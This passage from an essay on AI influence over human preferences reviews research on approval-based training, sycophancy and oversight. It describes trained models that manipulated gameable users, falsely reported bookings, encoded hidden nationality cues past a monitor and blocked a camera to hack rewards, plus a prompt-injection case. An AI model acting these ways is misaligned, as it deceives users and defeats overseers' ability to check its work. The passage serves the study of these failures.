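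Letting the person choose which kind of idealisation counts doesn't solve the problem. If his present self chooses, he may be torn, or may choose badly and never find out. If his idealised self chooses, he first has to say how to idealise himself, and almost any process of idealisation could produce a self that approves of that process.

Carlsmith considers the replies that the idealised selves might converge, or that it might not matter much if they don't. None of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want him to spend his life eating bricks, so he can be confident that this would be a mistake even if they disagree about much else.

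The second reply can be put in terms of the disavowed set. Let $D_1, \ldots, D_m$ be the outcomes that each plausible idealised self rejects. Then for every one of them,

$$D_1 \cap \cdots \cap D_m \;\subseteq\; D_i \;\subseteq\; D_1 \cup \cdots \cup D_m$$

The left side contains the outcomes that all of the selves reject, and the right side contains those that at least one rejects. Suppose a person can reach 100 outcomes and has three such selves. Each self rejects 30 outcomes, made up of 20 that all three reject and ten that only that self rejects. Then 20 outcomes are disavowed by every self and 50 by none, and for the remaining 30 the answer depends on which self judges. This standard is incomplete, but an AI could do a lot of good just by keeping people away from the 20 outcomes that every self rejects. It would still need to know which selves are plausible, and including one strange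 self could mean that no outcome is rejected by all of them.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested idealising a person in small steps, with each version of the person approving the next. The person could start with obvious improvements, such as removing the threat of a catastrophe, and let the improved version choose what to change after that. Carlsmith thought it reasonable to defer to this process. But it is also a series of individually approved steps, so it could in principle drift like any other. The reader accepted that even the early steps involve value judgements, and that the easy steps soon run out.

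Carlsmith himself thinks people can treat their idealised selves as advisers, but in the end have to choose for themselves what to value. That may be right for a person deciding how to live, but it doesn't much help someone judge Alice's assistant, because both Alices are ready to choose.

### Eight rules and one reluctant runner

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer could give an AI whose user's evaluations change. In one of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. In each round, her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, Diana scores a nudge at −100 and doing nothing at 10. When she is energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and doing nothing at −100, even for times when she is tired.

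If she starts out tired and there are three rounds, their numbers give these results:

| Objective | How it scores each plan | Always nudge | Do nothing | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each round by how she feels at that point | 100 | 30 | Nudge |
| Final | Every round by how she feels at the end | 300 | 30 | Nudge |
| Initial | Every round by how she felt at the start | −300 | 30 | Nothing |
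| Natural shifts | By how she would have felt without the AI | −300 | 30 | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the AI may not alter how her feelings develop | Not allowed | 30 | Nothing |
| Myopic | The present round only | −100 | 10 | Nothing |
| Privileged | By whichever Diana the designer picks (here, energised) | 300 | −300 | Nudge |
| ParetoUD | Allows only plans that no Diana ranks below doing nothing | Not allowed | Allowed | Nothing |

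Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana to exercise. But her example has the same structure as Bob's, with exercise in place of conspiracy theories. A real-time or final objective that gets Diana to exercise also leads Bob to believe conspiracy theories, and the objectives that protect Bob leave Diana inactive. Only the privileged objective can treat the two cases differently, because somebody has already decided which version of each person's preferences should count.

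The cautious objectives have other faults. Judging by natural shifts means forgoing the chance to help people become wiser than they would have been anyway. The constrained objective rules out good influence along with bad, as does the proposal to reward a music service for leaving tastes unchanged. A myopic system can still serve clickbait, which the user rates highly today but which makes her trust the service less tomorrow. ParetoUD can't harm any of a person's possible selves by that self's own standards, but in cases like Diana's and Bob's it allows the AI to do nothing.

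Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical. They use deliberately simple examples to prove that each objective can fail, but they don't estimate how often it would. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

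An obvious objection is that the model leaves out what makes the two cases different. Diana might have told the trainer on Sunday to get her moving on Monday, whereas nobody supposes that Bob asked for his conversion. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model cannot directly express a preference about being changed, but they doubt that designers could find and record everything of this kind that matters. If the difference between Bob and Diana is how the change came about, choosing among their various selves may be the wrong place to start.

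### Judging how the person got there

Abram Demski takes up this idea in *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025). He starts with endorsement, which he defines through trust in somebody else's judgement. You endorse Bob's opinion on a question if you expect that you would adopt it on learning what it was. Applied to your own future opinions, this gives a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed:

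$$P_{\text{now}}\big(x \mid P_{\text{later}}(x) = p\big) = p$$

If Alice knows that next week she will be 80% sure fast food is safe for her, she should be 80% sure today if she expects to reach that view by reading her test results. She shouldn't be if she expects to be drunk, or expects her assistant to spend the week soothing her. Demski therefore wants people to trust their future opinions only when they would reach them by legitimate reasoning. He distinguishes endorsement, which is what people do trust, from legitimacy, which is what they should trust.

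Demski applies the same idea to an AI. Suppose it trusts all of its own future beliefs. If it can predict that people will tell it on Wednesday that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it shuts down on Tuesday, which is useful. But it might also manipulate those people into approving of the manipulation, and then treat their approval as proof that it acted correctly. An AI that ignores feedback it got by manipulation has no such reason to manipulate anyone. Demski describes an envelope of situations in which people's feedback is still worth having, and wants humans and AI to work together to stay well inside it.

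This handles the soothed Alice better than any choice of standpoint did. Her contentment counts for little because of how she came by it, while her relief after the tests counts fully. It can also distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, and would reverse the verdicts if the facts were different. A trainer that got Diana running by making her ashamed of her body would be open to the same complaint as Bob's assistant.

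The process view helps less when nobody has corrupted anyone's judgement. The daughter's assistant told her the truth at every stage, and the self-torturer knew from the start what the dial would do. Both reached their outcomes by means that seem legitimate, yet both could still disavow those outcomes. So we can decide whose approval to trust by checking whether the process was legitimate, but a series of trustworthy approvals doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

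Demski suspects that legitimacy is as complicated as human values. He lists dozens of things that can make reasoning more trustworthy, such as sound logic, simple assumptions, independent arguments that agree, and the absence of an agenda. He doesn't expect anyone to complete the list, so an AI would have to learn the rest with people's help. Its early mistakes would have to shrink, as Christiano hopes an AI's mistakes about its overseer's wishes will. Demski admits that this may not work, because an AI that had learned to avoid most but not all ways of manipulating people could still do catastrophic harm.

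One commenter objected that people's ideas of legitimacy are as unsettled as the rest of their values. These ideas can conflict, and following different versions could lead to outcomes whose inhabitants would reject each other's. The commenter advised using people's existing notions of legitimacy to improve those notions, and accepting that slightly different starting points may lead to different results. Another commenter thought legitimacy was part of how to extrapolate within coherent extrapolated volition, rather than an alternative to it. If so, legitimacy is subject to the same branching that worries Carlsmith.

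### Defining legitimacy without the right answers

If "legitimate" only means "leads to the right values", the process view is circular, because it assumes the standard it was supposed to replace. Avoiding this requires a test of the process that a person could apply without knowing where the process ought to end.

Banning false statements is one such test. It would rule out most of what converts Bob, but not Carlsmith's novel or Wei Dai's honest assistant, whose slight bias leads Christiano to a false moral view.

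Another test Carlsmith discusses is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. A speaker who could convince an audience of anything is a poor guide to what to believe. However, people grow attached to whichever town they are born in, and few would call that mind control, though it would fail the test. Some manipulative messages would also pass, because they work only with their particular content.

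Another possible test is to tell people exactly how something is influencing them and count the influence as legitimate if it still works. Even the biased writing assistants would pass this test, because warnings didn't weaken their influence.

Asking for consent in advance works better. The original Alice could agree to hear medical evidence and refuse to let the assistant soothe her, without knowing what she would end up eating. The earlier self then has a veto over methods instead of outcomes, which leaves much more room to learn. Advance consent fails for people who choose their methods badly. Carlsmith mentions people who would decide early on to close off further inquiry, and so would consent to what keeps them from finding out that they were wrong.

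The remaining possibility is to rely on methods of reasoning with a good track record. Demski's list includes methods that have proved reliable in many other cases, and Carlsmith considers the suggestion that people should think about values in whatever way works on questions whose answers can be checked. This requires no prior knowledge of the right values. Carlsmith objects that a way of thinking may work well in physics, where there is a truth to find, but have no special authority over what to care about.

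Courts apply such a test when they exclude a confession that police got by torture, and they can do so without knowing whether the suspect is guilty. The rule rests partly on the widely shared moral judgement that torture is wrong, and partly on experience, because tortured suspects have confessed to crimes that later evidence proved they didn't commit. Tests for legitimate influence can have both kinds of support when an assistant lies to someone, threatens them or tries to persuade them when they are drunk. Experience can also support a test when the assistant changes someone's factual beliefs, since somebody can check whether Bob's documentaries are true. But no later evidence will show whether a reader was right to become an egoist, so a rule about the novel has to rest entirely on value judgements.

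## What training on human approval produces

Rules about legitimate influence protect people only if AI systems follow them, and training on human approval can reward a system for breaking them. Whether this training gives a system a reason to steer people depends largely on how long after an action its effects still count toward the reward.

### Rewarding a reply or a whole conversation

Suppose a man shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw, and rates each of its next three replies from 0 to 1. If the chatbot explains the flaw and goes on helping him honestly, he gives every reply 0.6. If it instead starts by telling him that his sceptical friends don't understand ambitious people, he finds this slightly odd and gives it 0.5. But he begins to trust the chatbot more than his friends, and gives the next two replies 0.9 each.

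Training that rewards each reply only for its own rating favours the honest opening, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. Training that rewards the whole conversation favours turning him against his friends, which earns 2.3 in total instead of 1.8. If $r_t$ is the rating of reply $t$, the two kinds of training reward that reply with

$$r_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

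where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later ratings count. In this example, the manipulative opening wins once $\gamma$ is above about 0.26. The AI that converted Bob to conspiracy theories had the same incentive.

RLHF usually rewards single replies, so it doesn't directly reward a model for influencing what people will approve later. A chatbot may still change its users' tastes by accident, and if developers train the next version on those users' ratings, the new version learns the changed tastes.

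A reward for single replies can also stand in for a longer-term goal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on the heart emojis that people attach to its chatbot's messages. The developers chose hearts partly because they predict which users will return. New users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point larger share of messages on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active one to two weeks later.

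Other researchers now train on whole conversations. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) presents a method that uses a reward for a conversation's outcome to work out how much each turn contributed. It tests the method on maths tutoring, document writing and medical recommendation. How much such training encourages steering depends on the outcome it rewards. For example, an AI tutor might learn to flatter students if it is rewarded when they say they enjoyed the lessons. Rewarding it when they pass an exam would encourage this less, because flattery can't easily help them pass.

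### How a single reply can win by flattery

The man with the business plan would give 0.8 to a reply that simply praised it. Training on single replies rewards this praise more than honest criticism, and the chatbot doesn't have to prepare him for the praise first. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a slight preference among annotators can become a strong tendency in the model. They start from the standard result for training that pursues a score while staying close to the original model:

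$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is that probability after training, $r$ is the score, and $\beta$ measures how strongly training favors high scores.

Suppose the original model agrees with a user's mistake in 20% of its answers, and annotators pick an agreeing answer over a correction 55% of the time. Agreeing answers then score about 0.2 higher under the formula that links scores to choices. If $\beta$ is 1, training raises the rate of agreement to only 23%. If $\beta$ is 10, the rate reaches 65%, and if $\beta$ is 20, it reaches 93%, even though the annotators were almost evenly divided.

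Fair scores don't guarantee safety either, because strong selection depends more on the best-scoring answers than on the average. Suppose most of the agreeing answers are clumsy and score below any correction, but one in ten of them, or 2% of all answers, is charming enough to outscore everything else. If the developers generate four answers and keep the highest-scoring one, agreement falls from 20% to about 8%. If they generate 50, it rises to about 64%, because at least one charming answer will probably be among them.

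The effect is small when the original model almost never agrees with a given mistake, because training then has few agreeing answers to strengthen. In experiments, Shapira and his co-authors found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tested.

Training a model on approval of single replies removes a reason for it to steer users towards a later outcome. But this training also encourages sycophancy, which is different from steering but makes drift towards the user's existing views more likely, because its errors all favour those views.

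### Training on users who can be gamed

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by other language models. The main model they trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with the simulated users, and the researchers then trained it to make conversations like the best-rated ones more likely and conversations like the worst-rated ones less likely.

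The researchers built four kinds of conversation. In the first, a user told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and liked replies that supported it. In the second, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for a user who couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. In the third, a user wasn't sure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. In the fourth, a user asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

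Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged the urges, falsely told users that it had booked their tickets, and agreed with political views however extreme. These are mostly ways to get a good rating immediately, and each therapy or political conversation contained only one reply.

The conversations about smoking and similar choices come closer to steering. Williams and his co-authors designed them so that users who took the harmful step enjoyed it, which could raise their ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased how often users took that step. It learned to influence users in a way that led to approval later, as the horizon argument predicts. But the researchers call this setup unrealistic because it assumes that every user has a good experience.

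Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers also tried making only some of the users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Suppose that 2% rate encouragement 1 and caution 0, and other users do the reverse. A model that always urges caution averages 0.98, and one that tells the two groups apart averages 1. Training still produced the second kind of model, and someone who looked only at average ratings would hardly notice the difference.

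The remedies worked less well than the researchers expected. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful therapy replies. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but the booking assistant then replaced its lies about bookings, which users would eventually have discovered, with a subtler tactic. It began to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

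Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change in the trained models, and the models that targeted 2% of users looked the same as the original. The models' written reasoning was no more reliable as a warning. When the researchers let a model reason in writing before it answered, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This is a problem for Christiano's proposal to ask an AI what it is trying to achieve, because such a model might well answer that it was trying to help. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this isn't good evidence of what the model was aiming for.

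The experiments are also a weak test of the horizon argument. Williams and his co-authors trained over as many as ten steps and saw no clear increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, and they expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve.

Simulated users may also behave unlike real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that models are more sycophantic than people in real conversations, whereas simulated users are more sycophantic than the models they talk to, and become more so as the conversation continues. Training against such users could exaggerate the problem. The finding about the 2% weakens this objection, since it requires only a few real people to rate harmful replies highly. Developers may also train on simulated users anyway. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) points to a growing body of work that describes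 the practice as promising.

Later work suggests that a model may become misaligned even when users reward nothing harmful. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model keeps learning from users who are harmless by design. Some of these users praise general features of its answers, such as clarity, and accept refusals without complaint. The paper concludes, as its title indicates, that misalignment can still build up gradually. These users were simulated too, by a model with 8 billion parameters. Neither experiment shows how often the much larger models people now use would learn to do the same.

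### Hearts and thumbs from real users

Meta's experiment used real ratings and produced much milder results. People gave hearts to about one message in a thousand, often as a warm way to end a conversation. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, giving this prediction no weight, moderate weight or heavy weight alongside the usual scores for helpfulness and safety.

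In live tests with at least a million prompts for each version, the version that gave hearts moderate weight got 9.7% more of them than the version without the new reward, and the version that gave them heavy weight got 28% more. Both scored lower on helpfulness and safety, although the moderate version lost little helpfulness. Most visibly, the tone became more positive and bubbly. Too much weight on hearts also taught the model a cruder way to get them, which was to keep ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!"

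A chatbot's overly warm goodbyes are harmless, but the reward model also gave justified refusals lower scores, because people seldom react to a refusal with a heart. Without the separate safety score to offset this, the reward model would have encouraged worse behaviour.

OpenAI made a more serious mistake in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

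The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes involving memory and fresher data, among other things. OpenAI's early assessment is that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. So training on approval doesn't inevitably produce a sycophantic model, and much depends on what else developers reward and how heavily.

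The company's own decisions followed the same pattern as the banquet. It normally tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. Each of these changes had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model sycophantic.

Unlike the daughter, OpenAI tested the final result before accepting it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the checks required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' favourable signals over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. Approval of the whole failed here because, like the earlier approvals, it depended on people liking the replies they saw.

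In its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The natural remedy is to reward responses that users still approve of after a week or a month. This might well reduce empty flattery, which people can tire of, but it also brings back the incentive that led Alice's assistant to soothe her.

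### What the tests of sycophancy measure

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews sycophancy tests, the first of which mainly checked whether a model repeated the user's opinion. Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. Later tests cover conversations and flattery that involves no factual error. SYCON Bench measures how quickly and how often a model changes its position when a user keeps pressing it. ELEPHANT measures how much a model affirms the image people want to have of themselves.

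SYCON Bench is more relevant to a series of steps, because a model that maintains its position once may abandon it at the fifth attempt. But it measures how users affect the model, and the concern about approval is mainly the model's effect on users. *PRISM-X* followed both sides of real conversations and found influence in both directions, with more sycophantic messages from one side tending to precede more sycophantic messages from the other. The users' own sycophancy rose only gently during a conversation.

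Friendliness may be part of the cause. *Pander Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of how much a model defers to its user, cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper titled "Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy". That fits Meta's result, in which training for hearts made the model warmer while its helpfulness score fell.

Researchers need a different measurement to detect steering. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measures how often a model uses manipulative methods separately from how well those methods work. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, Britain and India, and some of the decisions have real stakes. A model could have learned to manipulate people even if they find it easy to resist, and it could also change their minds by accident without ever trying to manipulate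 them.

### MONA, step by step

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to reward foresight without rewarding steering. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". The paper describes two types of reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. In single-step hacking, one bad action gets a high reward, as when the chatbot praises the flawed plan. Multi-step hacking needs at least two steps, none of which is enough on its own. Turning the man against his friends is an example, because the first reply increases the reward only through the ratings that follow.

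MONA training works as follows. The AI takes one step. An overseer scores it, taking into account both its immediate result and how useful they expect it to be later on. Training then makes the AI more likely to take steps with high scores, but the scores of later steps never count towards the reward for this one. The AI therefore learns to choose

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s_t, a) + r^A(s_t, a) \,\big]$$

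where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast. The long view comes entirely from $r^A$. As with Christiano's approval-directed agent, the AI plans ahead only in ways that the overseer can follow.

In the business example, let the man's own ratings be the immediate reward and let an experienced adviser supply the forecasts:

| Opening | His rating | Adviser's forecast | Score |
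|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the flaw | 0.6 | +0.3 | 0.9 |
| Turn him against his friends | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Praise the plan | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

Honest criticism now scores highest. But if the adviser wrongly thinks that praise will give the man useful confidence, and forecasts +0.2 instead of −0.2, praise scores highest, at 1.0.

Farquhar and his co-authors prove a theorem about such an AI's control incentives. An AI has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by controlling it directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning creates this incentive for every later state and reward, whereas MONA limits it to the present state, reward and approval. An AI trained with MONA can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the step they are judging, but not by preparing them to approve of a later one.

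### The three tests

The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. An automatic judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, so almost any program would pass. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, according to high-quality tests that neither model had seen.

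The second setting was a loan application. The model summarized the application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only that summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the summary presented her finances as sound. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the summary included a warning that she had very little money left over. A monitor that looked for references to nationality almost never flagged the summaries. MONA produced decisions about as good as possible without that information, and changing the nationality did not affect them.

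The third was a small game in which an AI is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an AI that blocks the camera with one box can push both boxes in and score twice. An AI that planned far ahead learned to block the camera, and one trained with MONA didn't.

These results support the horizon argument more directly than the experiments with simulated users do, because the researchers changed the horizon and kept the rewards the same. But they designed all three settings to reward multi-step hacking. The language tasks had only two steps, and none of the tests had a human overseer whose preferences could change.

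### What MONA costs and what undoes it

An AI trained with MONA doesn't pursue the total reward, so it will almost always earn less of it. Some of the lost reward would have come from cheating, but some may have come from excellent strategies that an overseer wouldn't recognize. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder but that turned out to be excellent. An overseer who agreed with them would have given the move a low score, so an AI trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

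Overseers can recover some of the lost performance if they judge steps by their results, but this can bring the hacking back. In the loan setting, the researchers based approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The model soon learned to hide clues to the nationality in its summaries again, because they led the copy to better decisions. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer in advance.

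Other researchers, by contrast, have suggested reducing sycophancy by showing overseers the simulated consequences of an answer before they rate it. This helps an overseer recognise empty praise, but it also rewards an AI for whatever makes the consequences look good. Farquhar and his co-authors would rather keep approval based on foresight, which is meant to avoid that incentive, and find another way to reduce flattery.

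The overseer in the camera game had perfect foresight at first. When the researchers added errors to its forecasts, fully short-sighted training worked less reliably, but they could still find a planning horizon that gave good results without hacking. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples to predict good and bad behaviour.

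Heath first checked the original result against data that the MONA team had released for a version of the game with a neural network. The AI hacked in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training. With MONA, it never hacked and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath did not rerun the experiment, so this check confirms only what is in the released data. With the best learned overseer, the AI also never hacked, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

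Heath points out that an AI that seldom manages to push a box into a hole has little chance to cheat at it. His training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most of them only once. They show that a learned overseer can be too weak to teach the task. We still don't know whether longer training would produce good behaviour or more hacking.

### Which of the three claims MONA answers

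MONA answers one version of the steering claim by removing the reward for taking a step now in order to win approval later. This training would give an assistant no reason to suggest inviting the colleagues so that the daughter would then accept a banquet. The assistant might still have other reasons, because a model can pick up goals or a character from the rest of its training, and MONA doesn't remove those.

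The protection also depends on what counts as a step. An AI can't gain from using one message to set up the next if the overseer rates each message separately, but if the overseer rates an hour of conversation as a single step, the AI can spend the first fifty minutes preparing someone for the last ten. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately, which may mean very small steps for a very capable system.

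The existence claim still holds. The daughter would approve every suggestion leading to the banquet if an assistant made them, so the banquet remains in her reachable set.

MONA helps with undirected drift only to the extent that the overseer's forecasts are right. If the daughter didn't foresee the large party, the assistant would still learn to suggest the large room.

Searching for the step the daughter would rate highest makes her errors matter more, as Christiano feared. Suppose every available suggestion would leave her worse off by as much as the typical error (one standard deviation) in her forecasts. If the assistant picks one at random, she recognizes the harm about 84% of the time. If it picks the one she would rate highest out of twenty, and her errors are independent, she recognizes the harm only about 3% of the time. An assistant trained with MONA would make the same choice,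 because the selection happens within a single step.

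## Changes to the approval procedure that would help

MONA changes what an AI gains from its suggestions, but the person still approves them one at a time. Changing what she approves, and when, could stop some of the bad series of suggestions that MONA doesn't.

### Comparing each step with the start

The daughter could compare each suggestion with her original plan as well as her current one, and accept it only if it beats both. In the example with scores for food, price and quiet, she starts at (5, 5, 5) and accepts (6, 6, 2). The next suggestion, (7, 3, 3), beats her current plan on two scores but is worse than the original on two, so she refuses it.

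This stops the assistant from lowering a different score each time, but it can still keep lowering the same one. If it suggests (7, 7, 0) instead, which leaves her father no quiet, she still accepts because the food and price are better than in either earlier plan.

The self-torturer would benefit too, though late. She would keep turning the dial until the next setting was no better than having no pain and no money. By then she would be long past the best places to stop, and she can't go back.

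Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested a similar check with 80 volunteers. In one of their examples, a user tells an AI agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into its report, and it then asks permission to send the report. The request looks harmless unless the user remembers the original restriction and knows what went into the file. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt to judge 12 requests, half of them harmful:

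| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

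Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts seems to have helped further, but the plausible range for that difference runs from 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. It made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People may also pay less attention in ordinary use, where harmful requests are much rarer.

The volunteers' preferences had no time to change, but a person whose preferences have changed may approve every suggestion even when comparing it with the starting point. In the compass example, once the daughter faces east, she prefers the next suggestion to the quiet meal she first wanted. Showing her the original request might make her notice the change, but it gives her no reason to reverse it.

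A rule she wrote on the first day wouldn't change as she did. This is close to Quinn's resolute choice, and it depends on whether people are willing to commit themselves. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Some participants approved every action individually. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information.

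The people with rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% for those asked to approve each action individually. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for only 16, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, whereas the other group approved 40%. Perhaps having set rules made them feel protected. Assignment to the groups wasn't fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules.

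Stricter rules would have blocked more, but they would also have let the earlier self veto changes of mind that come from learning, such as Alice's after her test results.

### Approving a plan and its forecast end

The AI could ask a person to approve a whole plan instead of each step. The daughter would have refused a plan that ended in a banquet if the assistant had shown her one, and she would have seen the total cost of twenty small price rises. The self-torturer could choose a final setting in advance. If the AI has to keep to the plan, this change also takes away much of the power of an agenda setter who waits for each answer before making the next proposal. If it can revise the plan at any time, the person is back to approving one step at a time.

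In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied 248 people using an AI agent for six everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation, and the researchers varied how much people were involved in each stage. Involvement helped people repair poor plans and correct errors during the work. But plans that merely looked plausible could mislead them into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Taking part also required a lot of mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, they made the plan worse.

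*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a single action. For example, Alexey Grigorev's plan to delete some duplicates was sensible, but the command that carried it out deleted his database.

The forecast may also be wrong. In the original dinner example, the assistant had no banquet in mind, so it would honestly have forecast a meal for eight on the first day. An assistant steering her towards a banquet could have given the same forecast dishonestly. Either way, the forecast would still be useful if she kept it and compared it with events. When the guest list reached twenty-five, she would know that the dinner no longer matched the plan she had approved.

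### Making sure the overseer understands

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a more demanding kind of approval in his 2023 talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. He expected AI to outperform people at nearly every job, which would create strong economic pressure to let it run companies and perhaps governments. To keep people in charge, he wanted an AI to take consequential actions only with the approval of someone who understood the reasons for them and their benefits and drawbacks. The AI might check that understanding with a quiz. Schulman called this restriction, which the AI would enforce on itself, a leash.

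Quizzing people on what an action would do before they can approve it would make it much harder to approve things without reading them. Most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a plainly dangerous command, but probably few would have done so if they first had to explain what it would delete. A quiz is also better than asking people whether they understand, since they may wrongly think they do. Hossain and colleagues cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) for the finding that an interface which helped people find an agent's errors faster also gave them false confidence.

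But the person learns only what the AI can teach. Claude and Grigorev both believed that the last command would remove duplicates, so a quiz written by Claude would have marked his wrong answer correct. Wei Dai's honest AI with a slight bias could teach its user every argument for a false moral view, and the user might get full marks. The self-torturer could pass a quiz before every turn of the dial, because her trouble doesn't come from misunderstanding any single turn.

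A threshold for "consequential" actions can also miss small actions that add up. If the AI has to ask before spending more than £1,000, it can make fifty payments of £900 without asking. Applying the threshold to the running total would fix this for money, but it is harder to track how far someone's preferences have moved in total.

The main drawback of these changes is the attention they require. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), an effective approver has to follow the agent's plan, remember what it has already done and anticipate side effects, and current interfaces don't support this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes signs of strain in the practice of approving individual actions. If 1% of an agent's 5,000 actions are consequential, and each of these needs ten minutes of teaching and questions, the overseer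 would spend more than eight hours on them.

Schulman expected people to want to drop the rule because it would slow everything down, but his most serious worry was that regulators would come under pressure to stop AI from doing things it ought to do. He compared this to the New York subway, which he said still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. He presented the proposal as preliminary and reported no test of it. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study had a much lighter version, with more to read but no lessons, and those with the best prompt still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

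### Disclosure and a second opinion

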